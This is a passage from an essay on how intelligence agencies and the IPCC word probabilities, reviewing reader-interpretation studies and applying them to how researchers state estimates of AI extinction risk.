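| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

The American list has two sets of terms. ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one set in a report, and those who mix them must add a note saying that the paired terms mean the same thing.

The United States and Britain share a great deal of intelligence but define some probability words differently. US analysts would call an event with a 40% chance "unlikely", while British analysts would call it a "realistic possibility". The British ranges also have gaps between them, and no phrase covers exactly 50%. The median respondent in Kucharski's quiz put "realistic possibility" at 60%, well above the British range, although the UK government writes that its terms match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible.

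Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), an analyst's judgement should contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, so that events could prove it wrong. "AI poses a serious risk of extinction" would fall short of this standard because it has no timeframe and it isn't clear that "serious" expresses a probability.

### Separating likelihood from confidence

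Both countries distinguish how likely an event is from how good the evidence for that judgement is. Lohn's two experts both put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, but they differ in the evidence behind that figure, since one has full knowledge and the other has almost none.

American analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. If an analyst writes, "We have low confidence that an attack is unlikely," a reader could conclude that an attack is likely, when the analyst meant that it is unlikely but the evidence is limited. The analyst can avoid this confusion by writing two sentences: "An attack is unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have only one source."

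The American intelligence estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction used confidence terms without explaining them, according to the National Intelligence University. After that failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring intelligence agencies to check whether their reports properly expressed uncertainty. The first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007 and required analysts to explain the basis for their confidence.

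British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state where the remaining doubt comes from and, where possible, what would reduce it.

That explanation is probably more useful than the rating. In its 1976 trial, the DIA also graded analysts' confidence in their sources as A, B or C. Marchio reports that readers showed little enthusiasm for the letters and that the agency dropped them. Similarly, a warning about AI that ends "low confidence" is less informative than one that ends "nothing like this has ever happened, and experts disagree widely".

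### A key or a number beside the phrase

Agencies usually print their scale as a table that readers can consult. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested whether such tables work. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia, and showed them eight sentences from American intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers had in mind.

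Wintle and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four formats. The first group saw only the words. The second could click on a link to the American scale, and the third could hold the mouse over a phrase to see its range. The fourth saw a mixed format, with the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

The main measure was how much a participant's range overlapped with the official one. If a participant takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover between them, an overlap of 53%.

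| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up range | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The overlap measure penalizes narrow interpretations, even those entirely within the official range. A reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 10–15%, for example, would score only 33%. A later reanalysis removed this penalty, and overlap rose in every format, but the brackets still had an advantage.

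Readers in the bracket group did best, as one would expect when they could copy the numbers. More surprisingly, 18% of their best estimates fell outside a range printed in the sentence they had just read.

The link failed partly because people rarely used it. Only 47% of that group opened the scale at all, and those who did looked at it for an average of two of the eight sentences. In a small pilot, only four of 12 people had noticed the pop-up, so Wintle and colleagues added instructions pointing it out. Even then, only 46% of participants reported using it.

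Looking at the scale helped only a little. The average overlap was 44% among people who had opened the link at least once and 49% among those who had used the pop-up, both well below the 66% for brackets. The benefit of looking could be even smaller, because people who looked may already have been more careful readers.

People also disagreed more about the negative words. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This is a problem for statements about AI extinction, because most published estimates would call for a phrase from the low end of the scale.

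### Words, numbers or both

If a number beside the phrase helps so much, the phrase itself may be unnecessary. An experiment published in 2021 tested this with the scale NATO uses, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. The results come from 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States, who first saw the NATO table and then read a forecast about 1,000 civilians displaced by a crisis. The forecast gave the chance that half of them would survive, or that half would die, in words, as a numerical range, or both.

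The table covers the 902 participants who saw NATO's scale with its numbers. Overlap here is the share of a participant's own range that fell inside NATO's range.

| Format of the forecast | Average overlap | Best estimates inside NATO's range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 40% | 40% |
| Words and range | 72% | 69% |
| Range only | 75% | 69% |

Participants who read only words did badly, although everyone had seen the definitions moments earlier. The median estimate was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Definitions therefore work only if readers remember them and prefer them to the meanings they normally give the words.

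About half of the participants chose to reread NATO's table before answering. Rereading it improved the answers of people who had read a forecast in words only, but they still did worse than people whose forecast had included a range. Another group saw the table without its numbers, and their best estimates of what the words meant were about as accurate as those of people who had seen the full table.

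Many participants who saw only words seem to have given up on translating them into numbers. In that group, 37% gave an answer between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% of those who saw both formats and 6% of those who saw only the range. About one in ten people who read words gave 50% as their lowest, best and highest estimate. They were no worse with numbers than the others, so they may not think of "likely" as standing for a quantity.

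The wording of the forecast may have made this worse, because the mention of *half* of the civilians could have made people think of 50%. This can't fully explain the difference between the formats, since all of them mentioned half, but it may have had more influence on readers who had no other number. The experiment would be worth repeating with a different event.

Adding the range to the phrase helped a great deal, and removing the phrase afterwards did no harm. The phrase may even hinder understanding when the probability is low. In a study of information about a cancer treatment, people overestimated the likelihood of side effects far more when they read a word such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10" than when they read only the number. In the laptop experiments, some people still used "unlikely (20% chance)" for outcomes that never happen.

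Combining words and numbers has advantages besides accuracy. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, review studies in which people considered hurricane forecasts more reliable when a number accompanied the words, and preferred information about rare industrial hazards in that form. They also cite a study in which people overestimated small chances of a drug's side effects more when given words alone than when given words with an exact number. Someone writing about AI therefore has good reason to add a number to a phrase, but less reason to do the reverse.

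A range in brackets can create a new misunderstanding. In an intelligence report, the range in "unlikely (20–45%)" defines the word. A reader could easily think the analyst considers anything from 20% to 45% plausible, even if the analyst is quite sure the chance is 25%. A writer who isn't bound by an official scale can avoid this by giving the actual estimate, such as "unlikely (about 25%)".

### Scales built from readers' own interpretations

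Another remedy is to change the ranges to fit how people already use the words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) object that small committees usually write official scales without checking how readers understand the terms. Ho and colleagues built two alternative scales from survey answers.

The first set of boundaries came from plotting people's best estimates for each phrase and marking where the curves for neighbouring phrases crossed. The second set came from membership functions, with each boundary placed where the next phrase began to fit better.

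Ho and colleagues first tried this on the climate terms of the IPCC. They built the scales from the answers of about 340 Americans, then checked them against the answers of British and Australian participants. The second method worked best and produced these ranges:

| Phrase | Range from membership functions | IPCC range |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–15% | Below 10% |
| Unlikely | 15–40% | Below 33% |
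| Likely | 40–75% | Above 66% |
| Very likely | 75–100% | Above 90% |

On average, 50% of British and 45% of Australian best estimates fell inside the new ranges, compared with 27% and 25% for the IPCC's ranges. The participants could consult the IPCC's table while they answered.

Part of this improvement arises because the new ranges cover every probability from 0 to 100%. The IPCC's ranges for these four phrases leave out everything between 33% and 66%, so an answer of 50% could match only the new scale. The new scale would also let a scientist call an event "likely" when it had a 45% chance and so would probably not happen. Even though this scale was fitted to ordinary readers, half of the British answers did not match it.

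Ho and colleagues then asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts on a training course how well each probability from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten, fitted each of eight phrases. They built scales from these ratings and checked them with 27 British analysts, who understood the new scales better than the official American and British ones of the time. However, the samples were small, and steps of ten points cannot show whether "remote chance" means 1% or 5%, a difference that matters a great deal when the risk is extinction.

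Wintle and colleagues applied similar methods to the answers of 809 members of the public, who interpreted the phrases without context. Their interpretations matched the American scale reasonably well, and better than those of Ho and colleagues' analysts did. But people put "almost no chance" higher than the official range and "almost certainly" lower. Hardly any phrase makes the average reader think of a very small probability, so a scale based on average readers will tend to lack a phrase for very small risks.

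### Why the agencies keep words

The UK government says it uses words because most judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure like "55%" would make them look more exact than they are. This is a fair objection to a single figure, but the yardstick already defines "likely" as 55–75%, so printing that range beside the word would add no precision that the government hasn't already claimed.

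Some analysts share the government's worry but may get over it. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial that Alan Barnes ran in his Canadian intelligence unit between 2004 and 2011, in which analysts wrote judgements such as "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first, especially if asked for percentages, because readers might think somebody had calculated the figures scientifically. Barnes reported that they got used to the practice and that the numbers made people pay closer attention to each judgement. He was promoting the practice, so his account isn't neutral, but the trial lasted eight years, which suggests the practice was workable.

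Words are also used to help readers who struggle with numbers, but Dhami and Mandel consider this mistaken because such readers can benefit from numbers too. Word scales are not easy for these readers either, since people with weaker numeracy tended to match the official ranges less well in the NATO experiment.

Words are also quicker to produce than numbers. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst argues that even the seven American categories are too many. The analyst recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written and edited used the scale, although words like "likely" were common. The analyst proposes four categories instead, so that analysts would not have to debate whether something is "likely" or "very likely".

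This is one person's recollection, but Dhami and Mandel also report that people don't use the terms on official scales as the rules require. Four categories would be easier to apply, but Friedman and colleagues found that coarser categories discard information, especially from the best forecasters. Someone describing small risks would need more categories at the bottom of the scale.

Some writers may prefer words because they are more persuasive. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) found in two experiments that people strategically chose their language to influence an audience. In one experiment, academic researchers described the effect sizes in economics papers to government policymakers. Intelligence analysts aren't supposed to do this, since ODNI forbids them to shape an assessment to support a policy. People who write open letters about AI usually want to change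 policy, and no such rule stops them from choosing the most effective phrase.

### Using a scale for statements about AI

An intelligence agency can offset some of the weaknesses of a word scale. American agencies must train their analysts in the standards every year and regularly review finished reports against them. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Organisation oversees shared standards for more than 1,700 analysts. Officials who read these reports every week can learn the terms or ask the writer what one means, as the State Department's chairman asked Kent.

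Agencies also make enough forecasts that their accuracy can be checked. Ho and colleagues mention a set of 1,514 strategic forecasts with numerical probabilities. If only half of the events that analysts called "very likely" had happened, the agency could tell them to use the term more sparingly. None of this guarantees that a fixed scale will work. Most of the experiments tested members of the public, so they don't show how well trained officials read a familiar scale.

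A public letter about AI lacks these advantages. Its signatories work in different places and have no training in a common vocabulary. Most readers see it once, often only as a headline, and nobody can score the accuracy of a single warning about extinction. Adding a footnote with the American definitions would do little good, because more than half of the participants in Wintle and colleagues' study never opened a key that was one click away.

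Even an agency loses most of its advantages when it addresses the public. UK Defence Intelligence uses the yardstick in the updates on Ukraine that it posts on Twitter, but most people who see those posts have probably never heard of the yardstick.

An AI company's risk reports are a more promising place for a scale. Anthropic publishes them regularly, and specialists read them closely and compare editions. The company could define "very unlikely" once, train its staff to use the definition, and print a number beside the phrase whenever it appears. Reviewers such as METR could then dispute the estimate as well as the reasoning. But both the American and British scales would need changes. The American one has no phrase for the sceptics' 0.1% because it stops at 1%, and on the British one both 0.1% and 4% would be a "remote chance".

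## The IPCC's calibrated language

The IPCC writes for governments, but its findings also reach journalists and voters. Its experience is therefore a better guide to how a fixed vocabulary would work in public statements about AI than the intelligence agencies' experience is. Scientists draft its reports, and 195 governments negotiate the summaries line by line, according to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a workshop on its methods.

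The IPCC uses *calibrated language*, a system of fixed likelihood terms and separate confidence terms. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the rules. The likelihood terms are:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
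| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use a few extra terms, such as "extremely unlikely" for 0–5%. They can base a likelihood on statistics, models or expert judgement. If they know enough to give a probability or a narrower range, the note says they should preferably give that instead of any of the terms. It also forbids using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. Someone who has no idea whether AI will cause extinction and calls it fifty-fifty would break this rule.

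Confidence describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". No formula sets the level, but confidence should increase with evidence and agreement. A confidence level is not a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't mean 80% or any other figure.

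### When authors may give a likelihood

The terms that IPCC authors may use depend on how much they know. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe six situations, which the table condenses to four.

| What the authors know | What they may state |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or the processes behind it are poorly known or hard to measure | Evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change or its order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
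| A range | A likelihood or probability for that range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event, or a full distribution | The likelihood or distribution, for which confidence should be "high" or "very high" |

Under the last row, which is the strictest, an author who thinks an event has a 5% chance but has little confidence in that figure shouldn't call the event "very unlikely". But the note is not entirely consistent. Elsewhere it lets authors leave out the confidence level when it is high or very high, which suggests that they could sometimes give a likelihood with lower confidence if they state that confidence level.

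### A climate finding step by step

In 2007 the IPCC judged a large, abrupt change in the meridional overturning circulation, the system of ocean currents that carries warm water north through the Atlantic, "very unlikely" during the 21st century. The example is useful here because such a change would be grave and has no modern precedent. The finding predates the 2010 note, but it shows how authors would apply the note's rules. The estimates below are invented.

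*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) recommends defining the event first. Readers who agree on what "very unlikely" means may still disagree about this finding because they have different ideas of "large" and "abrupt". A definition such as "the flow falls by 80% within 30 years" would remove that problem.

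Each author would then write down an estimate before any group discussion. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest this because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. Suppose the estimates ranged from 2% to 8%. If measurements, theory and several climate models all pointed to a gradual weakening, the authors might next rate the evidence as robust and the agreement as high, and so have high confidence in the result. They could then write "very unlikely" or, better, "a 2–8% chance". They would have to explain in the chapter how they reached that judgement.

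If the authors suspected that all the models had the same flaw, their confidence might fall to medium. They would then have to drop the likelihood and state only medium confidence that no abrupt change would occur. The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science used this form, expressing "medium confidence" that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. It separately judged that a collapse would very likely cause abrupt shifts in regional weather.

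The 2021 wording is more candid about the evidence than the 2007 wording, but it gives less information about the chance of a collapse. Readers who knew the scale could tell from the 2007 wording that the probability was below 10%, but they could not infer any limit on the probability from the 2021 wording, because medium confidence has no numerical meaning.

### Guidance for the seventh assessment

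The IPCC is preparing its seventh assessment and does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2010 note. The February 2026 workshop paper still cites the note as the basis for confidence statements, though the IPCC has not endorsed that paper. When experts met in December 2024 to plan the assessment, they discussed twelve topics that cut across its volumes, but uncertainty wording was not among them (IPCC, 2025).

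Researchers have complained about the system for years. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, mentions criticism that IPCC authors applied the terms inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. It also finds that the special reports continued a trend towards using confidence terms more often. If that trend continues, readers will get fewer statements that they can convert into a probability.

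Any change in the near future will probably be an addition to the 2010 rules. According to the workshop paper, there is room for supplementary guidance on particular kinds of evidence. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues including Mastrandrea, proposes such guidance for evidence about climate policies.

Some report writers see no need for new wording. After a large study in 2014 found that the public misread the terms, N. H. Ravindranath, who had helped draft that year's summary on cutting emissions, told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had seriously objected. But those policymakers had worked through the text with its authors, so their understanding is poor evidence of how a voter would read a single sentence in a newspaper.

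### Readers with the table in front of them

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have tested the IPCC's terms on members of the public in several studies. For the 2009 study, they recruited 223 people from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Participants read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest probabilities that seemed consistent with the sentence.

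One group saw only the sentences. A second group read the IPCC's table first and could reopen it at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

Having the table helped little. Among people who had it, 13.5% of the ranges they gave for the four main terms fell entirely within the official ranges, compared with 6.1% among people who never saw it. Most people's answers were too close to the middle of the scale. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, although the IPCC defines it as at least 90%.

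When the sentences included the ranges, 41% of best estimates fell outside the official range, down from 53% without them. The table compares the median best estimates of the groups that saw the ranges with those of the groups that did not.

| Term | Official range in 2007 | Median without printed range | Median with printed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
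| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

The results for the low terms are the most worrying for anyone writing about AI. Without numbers, the typical reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". Even when the sentence included a range below 10%, readers' median estimate for "very unlikely" was 17%. A researcher who called extinction "very unlikely" and meant 1% could therefore lead such readers to think the probability was far higher.

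These medians are also much higher than the 5% that Kucharski's respondents gave for "highly unlikely" on its own. Double negatives may be part of the reason. Three of the six sentences with low terms contained one, such as a claim that heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent, which a hurried reader could easily misread. But double negatives are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. People may also read a phrase differently in a real forecast than they do by itself.

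Participants who saw a narrow range printed for "very likely" gave ranges of their own about 11 points wide, compared with 23 points for those who saw the official range. So a writer with a fairly definite estimate has good reason to print a narrower range than the official one.

### Prior beliefs

The same team published a second study in 2012, with a national sample of Americans. The answers again tended towards the middle of the scale. They also varied with people's political ideology and beliefs about climate change, whereas the Illinois study had found no such consistent pattern.

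The benefit of printing the ranges, however, did not depend on readers' ideology or environmental views. This is encouraging for statements about AI, because some of their readers find extinction absurd and others expect it. A number should help both groups understand what the writer is claiming, even if it persuades neither.

### Twenty-four countries

The largest study, published in 2014, covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, with 10,792 valid responses according to the project report on Grantome. Participants read eight IPCC sentences. One group had the IPCC's table, and the other also saw the numerical range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

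Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, gives the share of estimates that were consistent with the IPCC's definitions:

| Term | Table only | Range beside the term |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Average of the four | 27% | 40% |

People in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Reading that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent, the great majority put the probability at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Printing the numerical range with the terms roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the two extreme terms.

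Even then, most of the answers fell outside the range people had just seen. In Wintle and colleagues' test of the American intelligence scale, by contrast, 82% of best estimates fell inside a range printed in brackets. The American ranges have two clear ends, such as 5–20%, which may make them easier to use than "less than 10%". The American definition of "very unlikely" also extends to 20%, so it includes more of the answers people naturally give. The studies differed in other ways too, including subject and participants, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered.

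*Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed from the IPCC's definitions much more than British readers' did, and varied more from person to person. In the 24-country study, printing the numerical ranges made interpretations more similar across languages. The case for including a number is therefore particularly strong when a warning about AI will be translated, because "10%", unlike "a meaningful risk", needs no translation.

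### Overlapping ranges

The IPCC's ranges overlap. An event with a 0.5% chance is "exceptionally unlikely", but it is also "very unlikely" and "unlikely", because all three ranges start at zero. An author could call such an event "unlikely" without breaking any rule about ranges, but readers would be left to think that the chance might be 30%.

Ordinary readers will probably assume that "unlikely" excludes very small chances, but the official definition includes them. Budescu recommends using ranges that don't overlap and always printing them beside the terms. He would also let authors narrow a range when they know more, for example by writing "likely (65–75%)".

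Because the IPCC's ranges overlap, "unlikely" covers nearly all the disputed estimates of AI extinction risk, including the sceptics' 0.1%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the concerned group's 25% by 2100. Printing "0–33%" beside the word would show readers its official range, but not which of these views the writer held.

### Chances below 1%

The lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers probabilities from 0 to 1%, so the same term applies to a chance of one in a hundred and a chance of one in a million.

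This seldom matters for a finding about past temperatures, because a scientist who is 99% sure and one who is 99.9999% sure would draw much the same conclusions. For extinction, the difference could decide whether a government should spend billions on prevention or nothing. The sceptics' and superforecasters' estimates both fall in this band, although the superforecasters' is almost four times as high.

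An AI version of the scale could add terms for one in a thousand and one in a million, but readers would have no established sense of what they meant. A number would be simpler, and the guidance note already allows one if there is enough information to support it.

### Would AI extinction qualify for a likelihood term?

If the IPCC's rules applied to the claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, there would be a straightforward case against giving it a likelihood. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, forecasters have neither past cases nor a good theory to rely on, so the processes count as poorly known. Experts also disagree enormously. For a finding with limited evidence and low agreement, the note tells authors to report the evidence and agreement without assigning a confidence level or a likelihood.

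The IPCC's guidance note offers grounds for giving a probability of human extinction from AI. It allows authors to state the likelihood of a single event and to base it on expert opinion. They can also use a formal survey of experts to produce a full probability distribution. Forecasting tournaments and surveys of AI researchers have already collected estimates of this kind. The note also asks authors to pay attention to unlikely outcomes that would be very large or irreversible, because people who manage risks need to know about them. Extinction is irreversible, so leaving out its probability withholds the information decision-makers most need.

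The case against is stronger under the rules as written. A well-run survey can still deserve little confidence as a forecast. Under the note, authors should have high or very high confidence in any distribution they take from experts, which would be hard to justify when the experts in the 2022 tournament disagreed so widely. An assessment could include those estimates as a description of what experts believe, but it couldn't present any of them as its own finding.

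Authors might try to avoid this by making a weaker claim, that extinction by 2100 is "unlikely" in the IPCC's sense. The sceptics and the concerned group could both accept that. Far more people would agree on that wording than on a number, though those who put the risk above a third would still object. But the note warns against findings so general that they lose their meaning, and this one would come close. Juanchich and colleagues also found that the word "unlikely" makes readers think that scientists disagree.

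Dividing the claim into parts is more promising. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to judge causes and effects separately when one finding depends on another. Authors could assess how likely developers are to build AI far more capable than people by 2050, how likely people would then be to lose control of it, and how likely that loss of control would be to cause extinction. The evidence might support a confidence level for one of these but not the others. Readers would at least learn which parts are in dispute, even if nobody could responsibly multiply the answers together.

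Applied strictly, the rules would produce a sentence such as "AI might cause human extinction by 2100 (limited evidence, low agreement)". This is honest, but a minister couldn't use it to compare AI with an asteroid impact. Some readers would also take "limited evidence" to mean that the risk is small, when it means only that little is known. If the assessors believed that the evidence doesn't rule out a substantial risk, they could reduce that misreading by saying so.

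### International assessments of AI

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is the closest counterpart in AI to an IPCC report. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, did not settle on a likelihood for loss of control. The summary reported that some experts considered it implausible within the next several years, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm would be severe.

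This resembles the IPCC's "low agreement" but is more informative, because readers can see the competing views. However, the summary attached no numbers to those views, and readers can't tell how many experts held each one. A survey asking the contributing experts about a fixed event and deadline would provide this information without committing the report to a single estimate.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members and must publish a summary report every year. Consistent wording is especially valuable in yearly reports, because readers will want to know whether a change from "unlikely" to "possible" reflects new evidence or a new drafter. The panel could copy the IPCC's practice of rating evidence and agreement separately, and have its members write down their estimates before discussing them. It would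 have less reason to copy the likelihood table, unless it added printed numbers and finer divisions below 1%.

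## Drafting a statement and testing it on readers

People who write their own warnings about AI can use words, a number or both, since they don't have to follow an official scale. They can also test how readers understand a draft before they publish it.

### Turning a first draft into a statement

Suppose an AI researcher who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5% writes, "AI could wipe us out, and the world must act before it's too late." Readers can't tell how likely the researcher thinks extinction is or what the world should do.

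The first step is to specify the event and the date by which it would happen. "Wipe us out" could mean the end of civilisation, but the researcher means the death of every human by 2100. ODNI likewise tells American analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, so that others can later check whether the analysts were right.

Any condition on an estimate belongs in the same sentence as the estimate. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked an audience at Harvard for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in might answer 20% to that question and 5% to the researcher's.

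Next, the researcher has to decide what is known and who knows it. Kent thought an analyst's duty was to decide how likely an event was and only then look for the language. The researcher should write down a figure, even if nobody else will see it, and check it by estimating the risk for a second deadline. If the figure for 2050 is higher than the one for 2100, the estimate isn't ready to publish. The researcher should write "we" only after asking the colleagues it includes.

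The UK government also wants its analysts to distinguish judgements that rely on information from those that rely only on assumptions. Test results from an existing AI model are information, but applying them to a far more capable model means assuming that it would behave the same way. Most arguments about extinction depend on at least one assumption of this kind.

The third step is to choose a format. This researcher has a fairly stable estimate and can give reasons for it, so a number is suitable. A writer who prefers words should avoid sentences such as "If companies build superintelligence, it might kill everyone." The UK government considers this use of "might" inappropriate because it implies a judgement without making clear what it is.

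The fourth is to choose the direction of the wording. "There is a chance that AI will" keeps attention on the danger, while "it is unlikely that AI will" turns attention away from it. Juanchich and colleagues suggest negative phrases like the second for claims that lack support and that readers can put aside. "Unlikely" therefore doesn't suit this researcher, though it would suit a speaker who thinks other people worry too much.

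The researcher could also describe the more probable outcome, as in "humanity will probably survive AI". In one of the climate experiments, readers thought more scientists would agree that warming was "likely" to stay below 2°C than that it was "unlikely" to exceed 2°C, although the two forecasts are equivalent. But a warning about extinction would be odd if it mentioned only survival.

Then the researcher should state the basis for the estimate. ODNI asks analysts to explain their uncertainty, identify developments that would change their judgement, and say how that judgement differs from what they published before. A researcher who said 2% last year should mention that and explain why the estimate has risen.

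Finally, the call for action needs its own sentence, because readers may accept the estimate and reject the policy, or the reverse. They may, for example, believe the risk is real but too low to be the top priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which the median American put the chance of extinction from any cause in the next 100 years at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to be society's very highest priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%.

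In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it had no significant effect on how people would divide resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare. These studies didn't ask about AI in particular, but they suggest that a researcher who wants a policy should name it rather than expect readers to infer it from "5%".

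The revised statement might read:

> I think there is about a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. This is my judgement, not a measurement, and it rests mainly on my doubt that people could control AI far more capable than they are. I would lower the estimate if researchers found a reliable way to check what such systems are trying to do. Governments should require independent tests of these systems before companies release them.

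The first sentence has to make sense on its own, because many people will see nothing else. In this version it identifies the speaker, the estimate, the event and the deadline.

### Three estimates on the official scales

The next examples use estimates close to those of the median superforecaster (0.4%), Hubinger (above 10%, though for a single decade) and the concerned group that Lohn described (25%). According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), leaders of AI companies have also mentioned figures of about 10–25% in interviews. The table shows the narrowest term for each example estimate on each official scale.

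| Estimate | US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | No term, because the lowest ("almost no chance" or "remote") starts at 1% | "Remote chance" | "Exceptionally unlikely" |
| 10% | "Very unlikely" or "highly improbable" | "Highly unlikely" | "Very unlikely" |
| 25% | "Unlikely" or "improbable" | "Unlikely" | "Unlikely" |

An estimate of 10% is at the top of the IPCC's range for "very unlikely". Someone who thinks the chance is 11% would have to write "unlikely", the same term as the speaker whose estimate is 25%.

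Both terms can sound like reassurance. Anthropic uses "very unlikely" for severe hidden misalignment when it argues that the risk from its models is low. A researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 10%, and wants governments to respond, would have to use the same phrase on the American scale. Readers could not tell from the sentence alone whether the writer meant to reassure or alarm them.

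The speaker at 0.4% has the opposite difficulty, because the British "remote chance" also covers risks more than 12 times as high.

### A speaker at 0.4%

This speaker could write any of the following:

- "There is a remote chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100."
- "I put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%."
- "There is a remote chance, about 1 in 250, that AI will cause human extinction by 2100."

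The first version will probably make the risk seem much larger than the speaker thinks it is. The median respondent in Kucharski's quiz took "remote chance" to mean 5%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which combines figures from several older studies, puts "remote" at 7%.

The number avoids that error, but some readers will overlook the decimal point or round the figure down to zero. It can also look more exact than it is. A speaker who would have been equally happy with 0.3% or 0.6% should write "less than 1%" or "roughly 1 in 250".

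In the mixed version, the word may still raise some readers' estimates, and a journalist may quote the phrase without the figure. The speaker should also decide what the sentence is for. If the point is that 0.4% is far too high for an outcome this bad, the speaker needs to say so in a second sentence, because many readers will take "remote" as a reason to stop worrying.

### A speaker at 10%

- "There is a small chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100."
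- "I think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100."
- "There is a small chance, about 10%, that AI will cause human extinction by 2100."

Readers of the first version may again think of a higher figure. People in the climate experiments took "a small possibility" to mean 15–19% on average. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* lists "small chance" at 29%, but that figure appears to come from only 27 answers.

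When a statement gives only a number, the main danger is that people treat a personal judgement as a measurement. Adding "I think" helps a little, and a sentence explaining what the number is based on helps more, as long as people who quote the number include that sentence.

In the mixed version, readers get the probability from "10%", so they may take "small" as a comment on how much the risk matters. Someone who would refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing will find that absurd. The speaker could drop the adjective and keep the positive direction, as in "There is a chance, which I put at about 10%, that AI will cause human extinction by 2100."

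### A speaker at 25%

- "There is a substantial chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100."
- "I think there is a 25% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100."
- "Humanity will probably survive this century, but I think there is about a one in four chance (25%) that AI will cause our extinction by 2100."

This estimate is the hardest to express in words. "Unlikely" is accurate on all three official scales but sounds dismissive, while emphatic phrases suggest too high a probability. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* puts "meaningful chance" at 72% and "non-negligible chance" at 60%. These are rare measurements of phrases that people use in AI warnings, though each again seems to come from just 27 answers. If readers understand "substantial chance" similarly, they will think the speaker expects extinction.

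The averages for "low chance" (28%) and "small chance" (29%) are much closer to one in four. But few people who believe that AI has a one in four chance of killing everyone would be willing to call it low or small.

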